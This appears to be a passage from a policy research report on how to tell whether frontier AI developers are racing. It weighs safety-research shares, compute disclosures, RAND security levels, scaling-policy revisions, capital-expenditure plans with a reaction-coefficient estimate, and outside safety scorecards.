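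The study shows how the three companies' published safety research divides between topics. It does not show what share of their published research is about safety, because it did not count their other papers. Anyone extending it past July 2024 should count all research papers by the same rules and update the search terms as fields get new names.

Paper counts may also understate safety work in an intense race. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety research that would help competitors build better models, so a developer might publish less while doing as much safety work as before.

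### What securities filings add

Publicly traded companies have to publish audited accounts. American accounting rules require a figure for total research and development expense, but not a separate one for safety. In practice, the filings mostly help with the denominator of safety's share of spending.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so 1% of that would be about $89 million. Revenue is a worse denominator for safety spending because it grew so quickly. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the same six months, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Anthropic would have had to multiply its safety spending by 14 over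 that year to keep it at a constant share of revenue.

Revenue also makes companies hard to compare. The Financial Times found that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. If OpenAI had put $340 million of that spending into safety, the share would be 1% of spending but 2.6% of revenue. OpenAI confidentially submitted its own application to go public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

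The text of a filing is weak evidence of how much a company gives up for safety, since it is written to inform investors and protect the company from lawsuits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may be more cautious than its filing suggests. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, but that duty does not require it to spend a set share of its resources on safety.

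Compute disclosures are more promising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) breaks down how the company uses its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, notes that they cover a single week in July. One large training run could distort a week's figures, so measuring a trend would require regular reports. The news report also repeats Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, which means the share of compute used for safety can't measure total safety effort.

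Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others elsewhere. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, user and purpose. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their hypothetical developer uses for non-capabilities research.

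### When AI does the research

Counting staff misses work done by AI. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task while people supervised. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how each kind of task was carried out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The estimate therefore relies on the company's own AI. It also doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work, as an estimate of the safety share would need to.

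Suppose Alder has 100 safety researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, and its AI agents do as much work as another 50 people on safety and 1,000 on capabilities. Safety's share of headcount is 17%, but its share of total effort is only 9% (150 out of 1,650). Alder could have moved most of its agents to capabilities to keep up with Birch without reassigning any employees.

These measures can also understate safety work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A headcount would include the two researchers but not the agents. The agents' compute cost only about $18,000, so they would barely affect the share of compute or money either. The experiment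 covered one well-defined problem, and other safety research may be much harder to delegate to agents.

Measuring the fraction of work that AI does can't replace a headcount. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI changes which work a company does. If agents run thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, AI's fraction of the work rises even if it replaces no one. Logging both agents' chip-hours and human researchers' time by project would be better.

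A constant share of resources spent on safety is also less reassuring when research speeds up. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that this threshold is roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. At double the pace, a safety team has half as long to study each advance unless its own work speeds up too.

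Competition limits what outsiders can learn about the share of staff, compute and money that developers devote to safety. METR's evaluators had deep access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

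### Racing or belief

A developer that thinks the risk is small may spend little on safety even if it has no rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that his outlook doesn't fit much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. Beliefs about risk are therefore a serious explanation for OpenAI's low share, although the company said in 2023 that controlling AI systems much smarter than humans would take scientific breakthroughs. A change of mind, a rival's progress and customer demand could each explain the gap between what OpenAI pledged and what it did.

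The timing of changes can help to separate these explanations. If developers are racing, safety's share of research resources should change with the gap between them and a rival. Beliefs about risk would not obviously produce that pattern, unless the rival's model also reveals something about the danger. Testing this would take regular figures over several years, but the public record so far consists of a broken or disputed pledge and scattered one-off figures.

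Internal budget decisions could show sooner whether racing explains a low safety share. If safety teams get everything they ask for, a low share probably reflects what the company thinks it needs, or a shortage of people to hire. If managers refuse their requests and cite a competitor's launch, racing is the better explanation. Lack of money is unlikely to explain a low share at Anthropic, which has $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, but chips and experienced researchers may still be scarce. Investors can also push for speed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

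A developer can also say what it would do if its rivals behaved differently. Anthropic expects that its published measurements, including its compute allocation, would shift if the industry coordinated on a slower pace. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and says it will lose to rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI. These statements suggest that its allocation depends on its competitors as well as its view of the risk. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said in advance how much its safety share would rise, so that outsiders could compare the promise with what it did.

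## Judging what security spending shows

Spending on security, meaning the protection of models and research from theft, needs to be recorded separately from the safety share, because either high or low spending may be a sign of racing. A developer that wants to keep its lead has a reason to spend more on preventing theft, but it also has a reason to spend less, because security measures slow down its own researchers.

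### When a racing developer pays for security

The main target for thieves is a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that hold the model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and make racing worse.

Suppose a developer, Alder, cares only about its lead over a rival, Birch. A new security measure would delay Alder by one month and remove a 30% chance that Birch steals its model and catches up. If Alder is six months ahead, the risk of theft reduces its expected lead by 1.8 months (0.3 × 6), so the measure is worth the delay. If Alder is only two months ahead, the risk reduces its expected lead by 0.6 months, so Alder does better to skip the measure. Racing can therefore raise security spending at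 a developer with a large lead and lower it at one whose rivals are close.

The result also depends on who the thief is. Criminals who stole Alder's model for fraud could hurt many people without helping Birch, so a developer that thought only about the race would ignore them unless customers or regulators penalized it. If a regulator forced Birch to adopt the same measure, the lost month would no longer reduce Alder's lead. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and chemicals. The bodies that set them up believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection.

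Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, mainly to protect its next model from theft. The delay is hard to explain only as an effort to preserve the company's lead. If theft would have erased a three-month lead, a six-week delay would have been worthwhile only if it removed a nearly 50% chance of theft. Anthropic may have thought theft was that likely, but it probably also considered the harm a thief could do with the model.

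### Attackers instead of budgets

Developers rarely publish their security budgets, and a budget would not show how much protection the money bought. A better measure is the strongest attacker a developer could probably resist. The American research organisation RAND used this measure to define five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing on interviews with about 30 experts.

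| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights |
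| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not serving customers sit on a completely isolated network |

SL4 would slow a developer much more than the lower levels. RAND says it requires significantly bigger compromises on productivity, and its list for SL4 includes putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. A developer could race hard and still reach SL3, but reaching SL4 would show that it accepts delays for security.

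RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Developers would train their best models on a network with no outside connections and move large files between sites on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model in several places. Suitable buildings and chips take years to get, so outsiders might see preparations long before a developer's security improves. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of choosing to. A developer could build everything and then put off the switch because of a rival, so it is worth recording both when it finishes building and when it switches SL5 on.

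Two assessors may give the same developer different levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures are enough against everyone to believing that no system will ever seriously hinder the most capable states. A level can also refer to either RAND's goal (the attacker to stop) or its list of measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind aligns its own levels with the goals, not the list.

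### Where developers stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (described in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had conceded that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, and said that no frontier developer met the standard.

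Other estimates come from outsiders with less information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. OpenAI may have improved between these estimates and the newspaper's report, or the assessors may have judged it differently.

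Security near SL3 is what one would expect from racing developers that buy the cheaper protections and stop where more would slow them down. It would also fit developers that don't know how to go further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more. If she is right, ignorance explains only part of the shortfall, but her comment doesn't establish that competition explains the rest.

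The scale is of little use for developers such as DeepSeek that publish their weights, because published weights don't need protection from theft. Comparing the security levels of American and Chinese companies would therefore be a poor way to judge which side is racing harder.

### Commitments that change before a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger security once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. One of its standards is ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's SL3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

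Until version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. Version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic calls this a minor revision in its changelog. One explanation, presumed in the post that estimated OpenAI's level, is that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. Another is that Anthropic found, while preparing for the launch, that the old wording was stricter than it had intended. Either way, ASL-3 now requires less than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

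The timing suggests that the coming release prompted the change, since Anthropic could have kept the old wording and launched later if it needed more time. The timing is much weaker evidence that a rival prompted it. OpenAI had released o3 the month before, but frontier developers release models so often that almost any policy change will fall close to a rival's launch.

Policy changes also fall close to a company's own launches by chance. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the last being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Three took effect 14 to 16 days before its next release near the frontier. A random date between its February and July releases had a 28% chance of falling within the 16 days before the next one, so three or more of five random dates would do so about 14% of the time. The content of the changes matters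 more than their dates. For example, the 2 April version mostly clarified wording, while the late May version revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

For each change to a commitment, a researcher should record whether it loosens or tightens a requirement and whether the next model would have broken the old rule. A commitment may also depend on rivals from the start. For example, Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for models that automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

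### Thefts, copying and hiring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

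Lesser breaches are easier to find. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages, and one in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Such incidents show weaknesses, but their number rises when there are more attackers or when companies are more honest about breaches, as well as when companies neglect security.

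Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, through distillation (training their own models on its answers). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies warned in September 2026 that six companies based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The copying is better evidence about the companies that do it, which are using their rivals' work to catch up, than about the security of the companies they copy. Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, but limits on how much one account can query a model, which RAND includes in SL3, may help.

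Hiring gives some idea of which threats a company takes seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. To measure hiring, a researcher could save each developer's job listings every month and calculate the share that are for security, counting counter-espionage separately from routine work such as fraud prevention. Listings show which jobs a company wants to fill, so security listings may rise because the company is struggling to fill them.

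Securities filings are less helpful. American rules require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risks and to disclose serious incidents promptly, but not to report what they spend on security. Once Anthropic is listed, its filings may therefore reveal more about breaches than about security budgets.

### What secrecy hides

Better security makes most other indicators harder to collect. The ASL-3 controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024 used several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role to limit access to information such as training techniques. Under such rules, fewer employees know how the company divides its compute or why it moved a launch date, so fewer can tell anyone. The draft SL5 standard adds restrictions on the most trusted employees that continue after they leave.

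Protecting research ideas requires even more secrecy than protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A developer that wants to keep its methods from rivals may have to publish fewer papers and say less about its staff and experiments, but estimates of the safety share rely on this information.

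The missing data are unlikely to be a random sample. If developers become more secretive as they race harder, they will publish the fewest figures when racing is most intense, and an average of the published figures will understate it. It helps to keep a list of the figures each developer has stopped publishing and when it stopped. Secrecy may also make racing worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint harder to sustain when they learn of each other's progress late.

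Security levels are hard to check from outside because a full description of a company's defences would help attackers. In one option that Mitch and colleagues describe, outside auditors would inspect each developer, and a public registry would list the ones that passed without revealing how their defences work.

### A rival or a new threat

A new threat should make every exposed developer tighten its security at about the same time, whether or not it is ahead. The September warning about distillation, for example, gave the makers of all four copied models the same reason to act. If only the leader tightens its security, or if it does so as its lead grows, racing is a better explanation. A developer may also tighten its security because its own model has become more dangerous, as Anthropic's policy requires, even if there is no new attacker and its rivals haven't changed.

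When the rival is also the security threat, the timing of spending can't show which one a developer is responding to. What the developer protects may then be more informative. Guarding training methods mostly denies competitors a short cut, while guarding the weights of a model that could help build weapons also protects the public. Cooperation is another clue. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as its director told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. A company whose only aim was to stay ahead of the other members would have little reason to help them. But all six may still be guarding a common lead over Chinese developers, so the same spending can be weak evidence that they are racing each other and stronger evidence that they are racing Chinese developers.

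Cuts in security are easier to interpret than increases, because a new threat cannot explain them. A developer might drop a measure that proved useless, but it would have no reason to wait for a launch before dropping it. The clearest evidence of racing would be a security team's dated request that managers refused because meeting it would have let a rival release first.

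## Reading investment in chips and data centres

Spending on chips and data centres is much easier to see than spending on security. The largest American technology companies report their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power) every quarter, and usually say how much they plan to spend over the year. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, spent about $410 billion in 2025. At the upper end of their October plans, they would spend $740 billion in 2026, 80% more. Such totals, which people often cite as proof of a race, include spending that has nothing to do with AI, and they could be just as large if the companies were only trying to serve their customers.

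### From headline totals to AI spending

Companies revise their investment plans, so it helps to save the plans as they stood at several dates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the plans for 2026 at three points in the year, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
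| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |

The next step is to remove spending that isn't on AI. Amazon's figure needs the biggest correction because it also includes warehouses and delivery. Its cloud division, AWS, which rents computing power to other companies, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%. At that share, about $143 billion of the $220 billion plan would go to AWS.

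By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS's spending doubled in a year while the rest of Amazon's grew about two and a half times, so counting all of Amazon's spending as AI also overstates how fast its AI spending is rising.

The other three companies' figures are harder to correct. Alphabet says only that the "vast majority" of its spending went to technical infrastructure. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that roughly half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion of spending in the third quarter of 2025 went on processors and on replacing old equipment, which doesn't necessarily add capacity. If a tenth of these three companies' spending is not for AI, the $740 billion falls to about $610 billion. The tenth is a guess, and some of AWS's spending isn't for AI either, so a researcher should publish a range and use the same assumptions every quarter.

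Leases need the same care because companies differ in whether their spending figures include them. Amazon's $220 billion plan covers cash spending but not finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases made with borrowed money. Microsoft's quarterly figures include them. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate by FactSet, a financial data company, that the big cloud companies' 2026 spending will be close to $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments.

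### What companies have promised to buy

Capital expenditure shows what a company has bought, sometimes years after it decided to buy. A company's commitments to future purchases are dated closer to the decision, so they are more useful for spotting a reaction to a rival.

By Bloomberg's count, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) breaks this down into $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. A similar count in July came to $2.4 trillion but excluded Oracle, so part of the increase comes from adding Oracle.

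Adding these commitments to capital expenditure would count chip orders twice, first as commitments and again as capital expenditure when the chips arrive. The $3 trillion also can't be turned into a yearly figure without the payment dates, since some leases run for 30 years. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the count, adds that the companies' definitions differ. Meta's figure includes consumer hardware, Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, and Microsoft's purchase orders date from June.

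Alphabet's quarterly filing shows why each type of promise needs its own line. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, the company had three large obligations at the end of September:

- Purchase commitments of $924.4 billion.
- Leases worth $130.5 billion, for energy and data centres, that were still to begin.
- Guarantees and similar support worth $98.5 billion for data centres and power equipment that belong to other companies, which Alphabet pays only if those companies fail to.

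Alphabet's purchase commitments had been $811 billion at the end of June, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis. They therefore grew by $113 billion in three months, even after deliveries reduced the total. That increase is more than twice Alphabet's capital expenditure in the same quarter, so tracking only the expenditure would have missed most of what Alphabet decided to buy.

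A company's reported lease commitment can also understate what it has taken on. Meta agreed to rent Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana, for four years from 2029, and reports an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion. It can extend the lease to 20 years and has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before then. Meta considers a payout unlikely and records no liability for this promise.

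### Counting each chip once

Rented chips can appear in two companies' figures. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to Alder for five years at $3 billion a year. The cloud company reports $10 billion of capital expenditure and Alder reports a $15 billion commitment. Adding the two figures gives $25 billion, though the chips cost only $10 billion.

Alphabet is on both sides of such deals. It rents computing capacity from SpaceX to cover shortages, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of its July earnings call. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) describes how it also sells systems built around TPUs, its own AI chips. The Wall Street Journal's analysis of nine companies, which also reaches about $3 trillion, has a related problem because it includes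 the chip suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD alongside their customers. The total can include both a customer's order for chips and the supplier's order for the parts.

Analysts should count a chip under the company that bought it from the maker if they want to know how much the industry is building, and under the company that uses it if they are studying a race between frontier developers. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the compute expense in its filing is a better measure of its own effort than Amazon's capital expenditure is.

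### Building because customers are waiting

The demand reading of these figures is that companies build because they already have more customers than they can serve. If so, order backlogs would grow, capacity would be short, and prices would hold up as new data centres open.

Google's cloud business fits this well. Its backlog of signed contracts that have not yet produced revenue was $155 billion in autumn 2025, according to moomoo's *Alphabet Q3 2025 earnings conference call* (2025). A year later Alphabet reported $567.7 billion. Sundar Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, and growth passed 100% in the third. If Google had built too much, it would probably have had to cut prices, but Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that its cloud profit margin widened to 36.2%.

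In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also said that demand exceeded supply, and that the company had lacked space and power more than chips. In CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, she explains that Microsoft limits the risk of overinvesting by matching its purchases of chips and other short-lived equipment to the length of customers' contracts. A company responding to customer demand would behave this way. Microsoft can't do the same with buildings, which it expects to use for 15 years or more.

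A backlog can itself come from a race, though. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog. If OpenAI orders more computing power because Anthropic has, demand would explain Microsoft's investment but not the industry's, because the orders would come from a race between developers. The most useful figure is therefore the share of a backlog that comes from frontier developers. A smaller correction is to exclude customers that the company partly owns, such as Crux AI, a joint venture that accounts for $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog.

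Google's allocation of its own computing power is harder to explain by demand. According to StatementDog's summary, Google puts developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) first, ahead of Search, YouTube and cloud customers. Google may be doing this to stay ahead of rivals, or because it expects the research to earn more in the long run than serving today's customers.

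### Building because rivals build

If investment in chips and data centres reflects a race, companies build because they fear what will happen if a rival builds more. Spending should then run ahead of revenue, one company's increases should follow another's, and executives should worry more about spending too little than too much.

Whether spending is ahead of revenue depends on which revenue one uses. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from 23% of its total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 40% a year later. But capital expenditure grew only slightly faster than revenue from the cloud business, which sells the computing power (114% against 103% over that year). Companies also have to build data centres before they can earn anything from them, so spending runs ahead of revenue in any rapid expansion.

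Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure, shows how far companies are stretching their finances. For the four companies together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count, and it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June to help pay for its expansion. Its third-quarter shortfall of $9.1 billion includes $5.2 billion for a European fine, so the full figure overstates the strain from investment.

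Investors do not always want more spending. Amazon's share price fell after its October results, and *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) links the fall to the company's spending. Amazon kept its plan, so it was willing to disappoint shareholders, but its motive might have been either competition with a rival or the expectation of a large profit.

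Investment can also create pressure to race later. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion of AI spending over five years, and argues that frontier developers can earn it back only by outpacing competitors. If so, heavy spending could come before racing even if rivalry had nothing to do with the decision to spend.

Executives say that underspending is the greater danger. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", because Google could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere. On Meta's call a week later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would "rather risk building capacity before it is needed" than too late, because new capacity takes so long to arrive. In October 2026 Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity"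 and told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

None of these three gave a rival's spending as the reason. Zuckerberg came closer in a Bloomberg interview in July 2024, when he said that a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The earnings calls are weak evidence against racing, since executives have a strong incentive to talk to investors about customers rather than fear of competitors. When coding such statements, it is best to record both the preference for overspending and the reason given for it.

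### Estimating a reaction coefficient

Richardson modelled one country's arms spending as depending on its rival's, and the same idea works for companies' spending plans. The simplest version divides the change in a company's planned spending by the combined change in its rivals' plans. The table shows this calculation using the midpoints of the plans above, in billions of dollars, and treats Microsoft's January estimate as exactly 140.

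| Company | Own change, January to July | Rivals' change, January to July | Coefficient in the same period | Own change, July to October | Coefficient with a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +20 | +67.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabet | +20 | +67.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | +12.5 | +75 | 0.17 | +2.5 | 0.03 |
| Microsoft | +35 | +52.5 | 0.67 | −5 | −0.10 |

The strong coefficients in the same period could reflect companies reacting to each other, or all four raising their plans because of growing demand. The last column compares each company's later change with its rivals' earlier one, which is the order a reaction would follow, and shows almost no reaction. But by October a company can do little to change what it spends that year, so plans for the following year would be a better test.

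A proper estimate needs many quarters and has to allow for demand:

change in own plan = *a* + *k* × (rivals' changes in the previous quarter) + *d* × (change in own backlog) + error

Here *k* is the reaction coefficient, *d* is the effect of the company's own orders and *a* is its usual revision. Suppose the true value of *k* is 0.3, rivals' combined revisions typically vary by $20 billion, and the company's own revisions vary by $15 billion for unrelated reasons. Even ignoring backlog, three years of quarterly data would give a 95% interval for *k* of about −0.2 to 0.8. That range includes no reaction, a strong reaction and a slight tendency to cut back when rivals spend more.

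Pooling the four companies helps less than it seems to, because the same news affects all of their plans in the same quarter. Subtracting each quarter's average revision to remove the shared news breaks the estimate. If Meta's revision is $5 billion above the average, the combined revision of Meta's rivals is automatically $5 billion below the average for such totals. The coefficient relating a company's revision to its rivals' combined revision in the same quarter is then always −1, whatever the companies did. Using the rivals' revisions from the previous quarter doesn't solve the problem, because a company reacting to its rivals then looks identical to one reversing its own last revision. A researcher can avoid this by giving each company its own list of rivals, drawn up from earlier documents.

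Changes that affect only one company are more informative. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity that it still wanted. If a rival with no such delays then changed its own plan, growing demand would be a poor explanation. Estimating a coefficient would require a collection of these cases, and outsiders would still have to check that the same delays hadn't hit the rival.

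### Public computing programmes

Company spending is a poor guide to how hard states are racing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts AI capital expenditure in 2025 at $490 billion for American firms and $98 billion for Chinese firms, but notes that China also supports AI through direct government investment. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, so low Chinese spending may partly result from American racing. The controls are also a way of competing, and investment figures don't include them. China focuses more on spreading AI through its economy than on building the most advanced models, so some of its effort would appear in adoption subsidies rather than spending on chips.

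Stargate, the largest project in the United States with government backing, is mostly private. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced it at the White House in January 2025 and said they intended to invest $500 billion in data centres. Counting it as a public programme would exaggerate government spending, and adding it to Oracle's commitments could count the same buildings twice.

The government's own programmes are smaller and have different aims. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, mainly to give academic researchers access to computing power, which would be useful whatever China did. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which connects the Energy Department's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. That order, by contrast, describes America as being in a race for global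 technology dominance.

China's programmes are similarly mixed. A national project begun in 2022 moves computing to western regions, where energy is cheaper, which makes sense for domestic reasons. The latest five-year plan gives priority to self-reliance in chips and computing power, which is easier to explain as a response to American export controls.

China has also published target dates that an observer can check. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If Beijing had brought the 2030 date forward after an American advance, that would be good evidence that it was reacting. JPMorganChase instead describes the new five-year plan as a stronger commitment to the existing course.

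In February 2025, the European Commission announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race to the United States and China. Most of the €200 billion was to come from private investors, so the total is weak evidence of what European governments would give up to keep pace. The amount of public money they approve, and whether they change it after a rival's announcement, would be better evidence.

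## Using outside scorecards of developers' safety practices

Investment figures show how much a company spends on moving faster, but they are a poor guide to which safeguards it gives up. Several outside organisations grade developers' safety practices, using the companies' published policies, reported tests and answers to questionnaires. If a developer drops safeguards to keep up with a rival, its grades should fall.

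### How documents become grades

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it publishes the index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.
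- Current harms (9) covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the company's published policy for managing extreme risks.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
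- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. They sort the evidence by indicator and pass it to a panel of outside experts, seven in the latest edition. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains he or she knows, using a fixed standard rather than a curve, and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute then converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

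A company that does not reply to the survey still gets a grade. Four of the nine did not reply in 2026, and the experts graded them on public evidence alone. Replying is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that does not reply loses some marks directly and may lose more where there is little public evidence.

### Four editions of grades

The index has appeared four times since late 2024.

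| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
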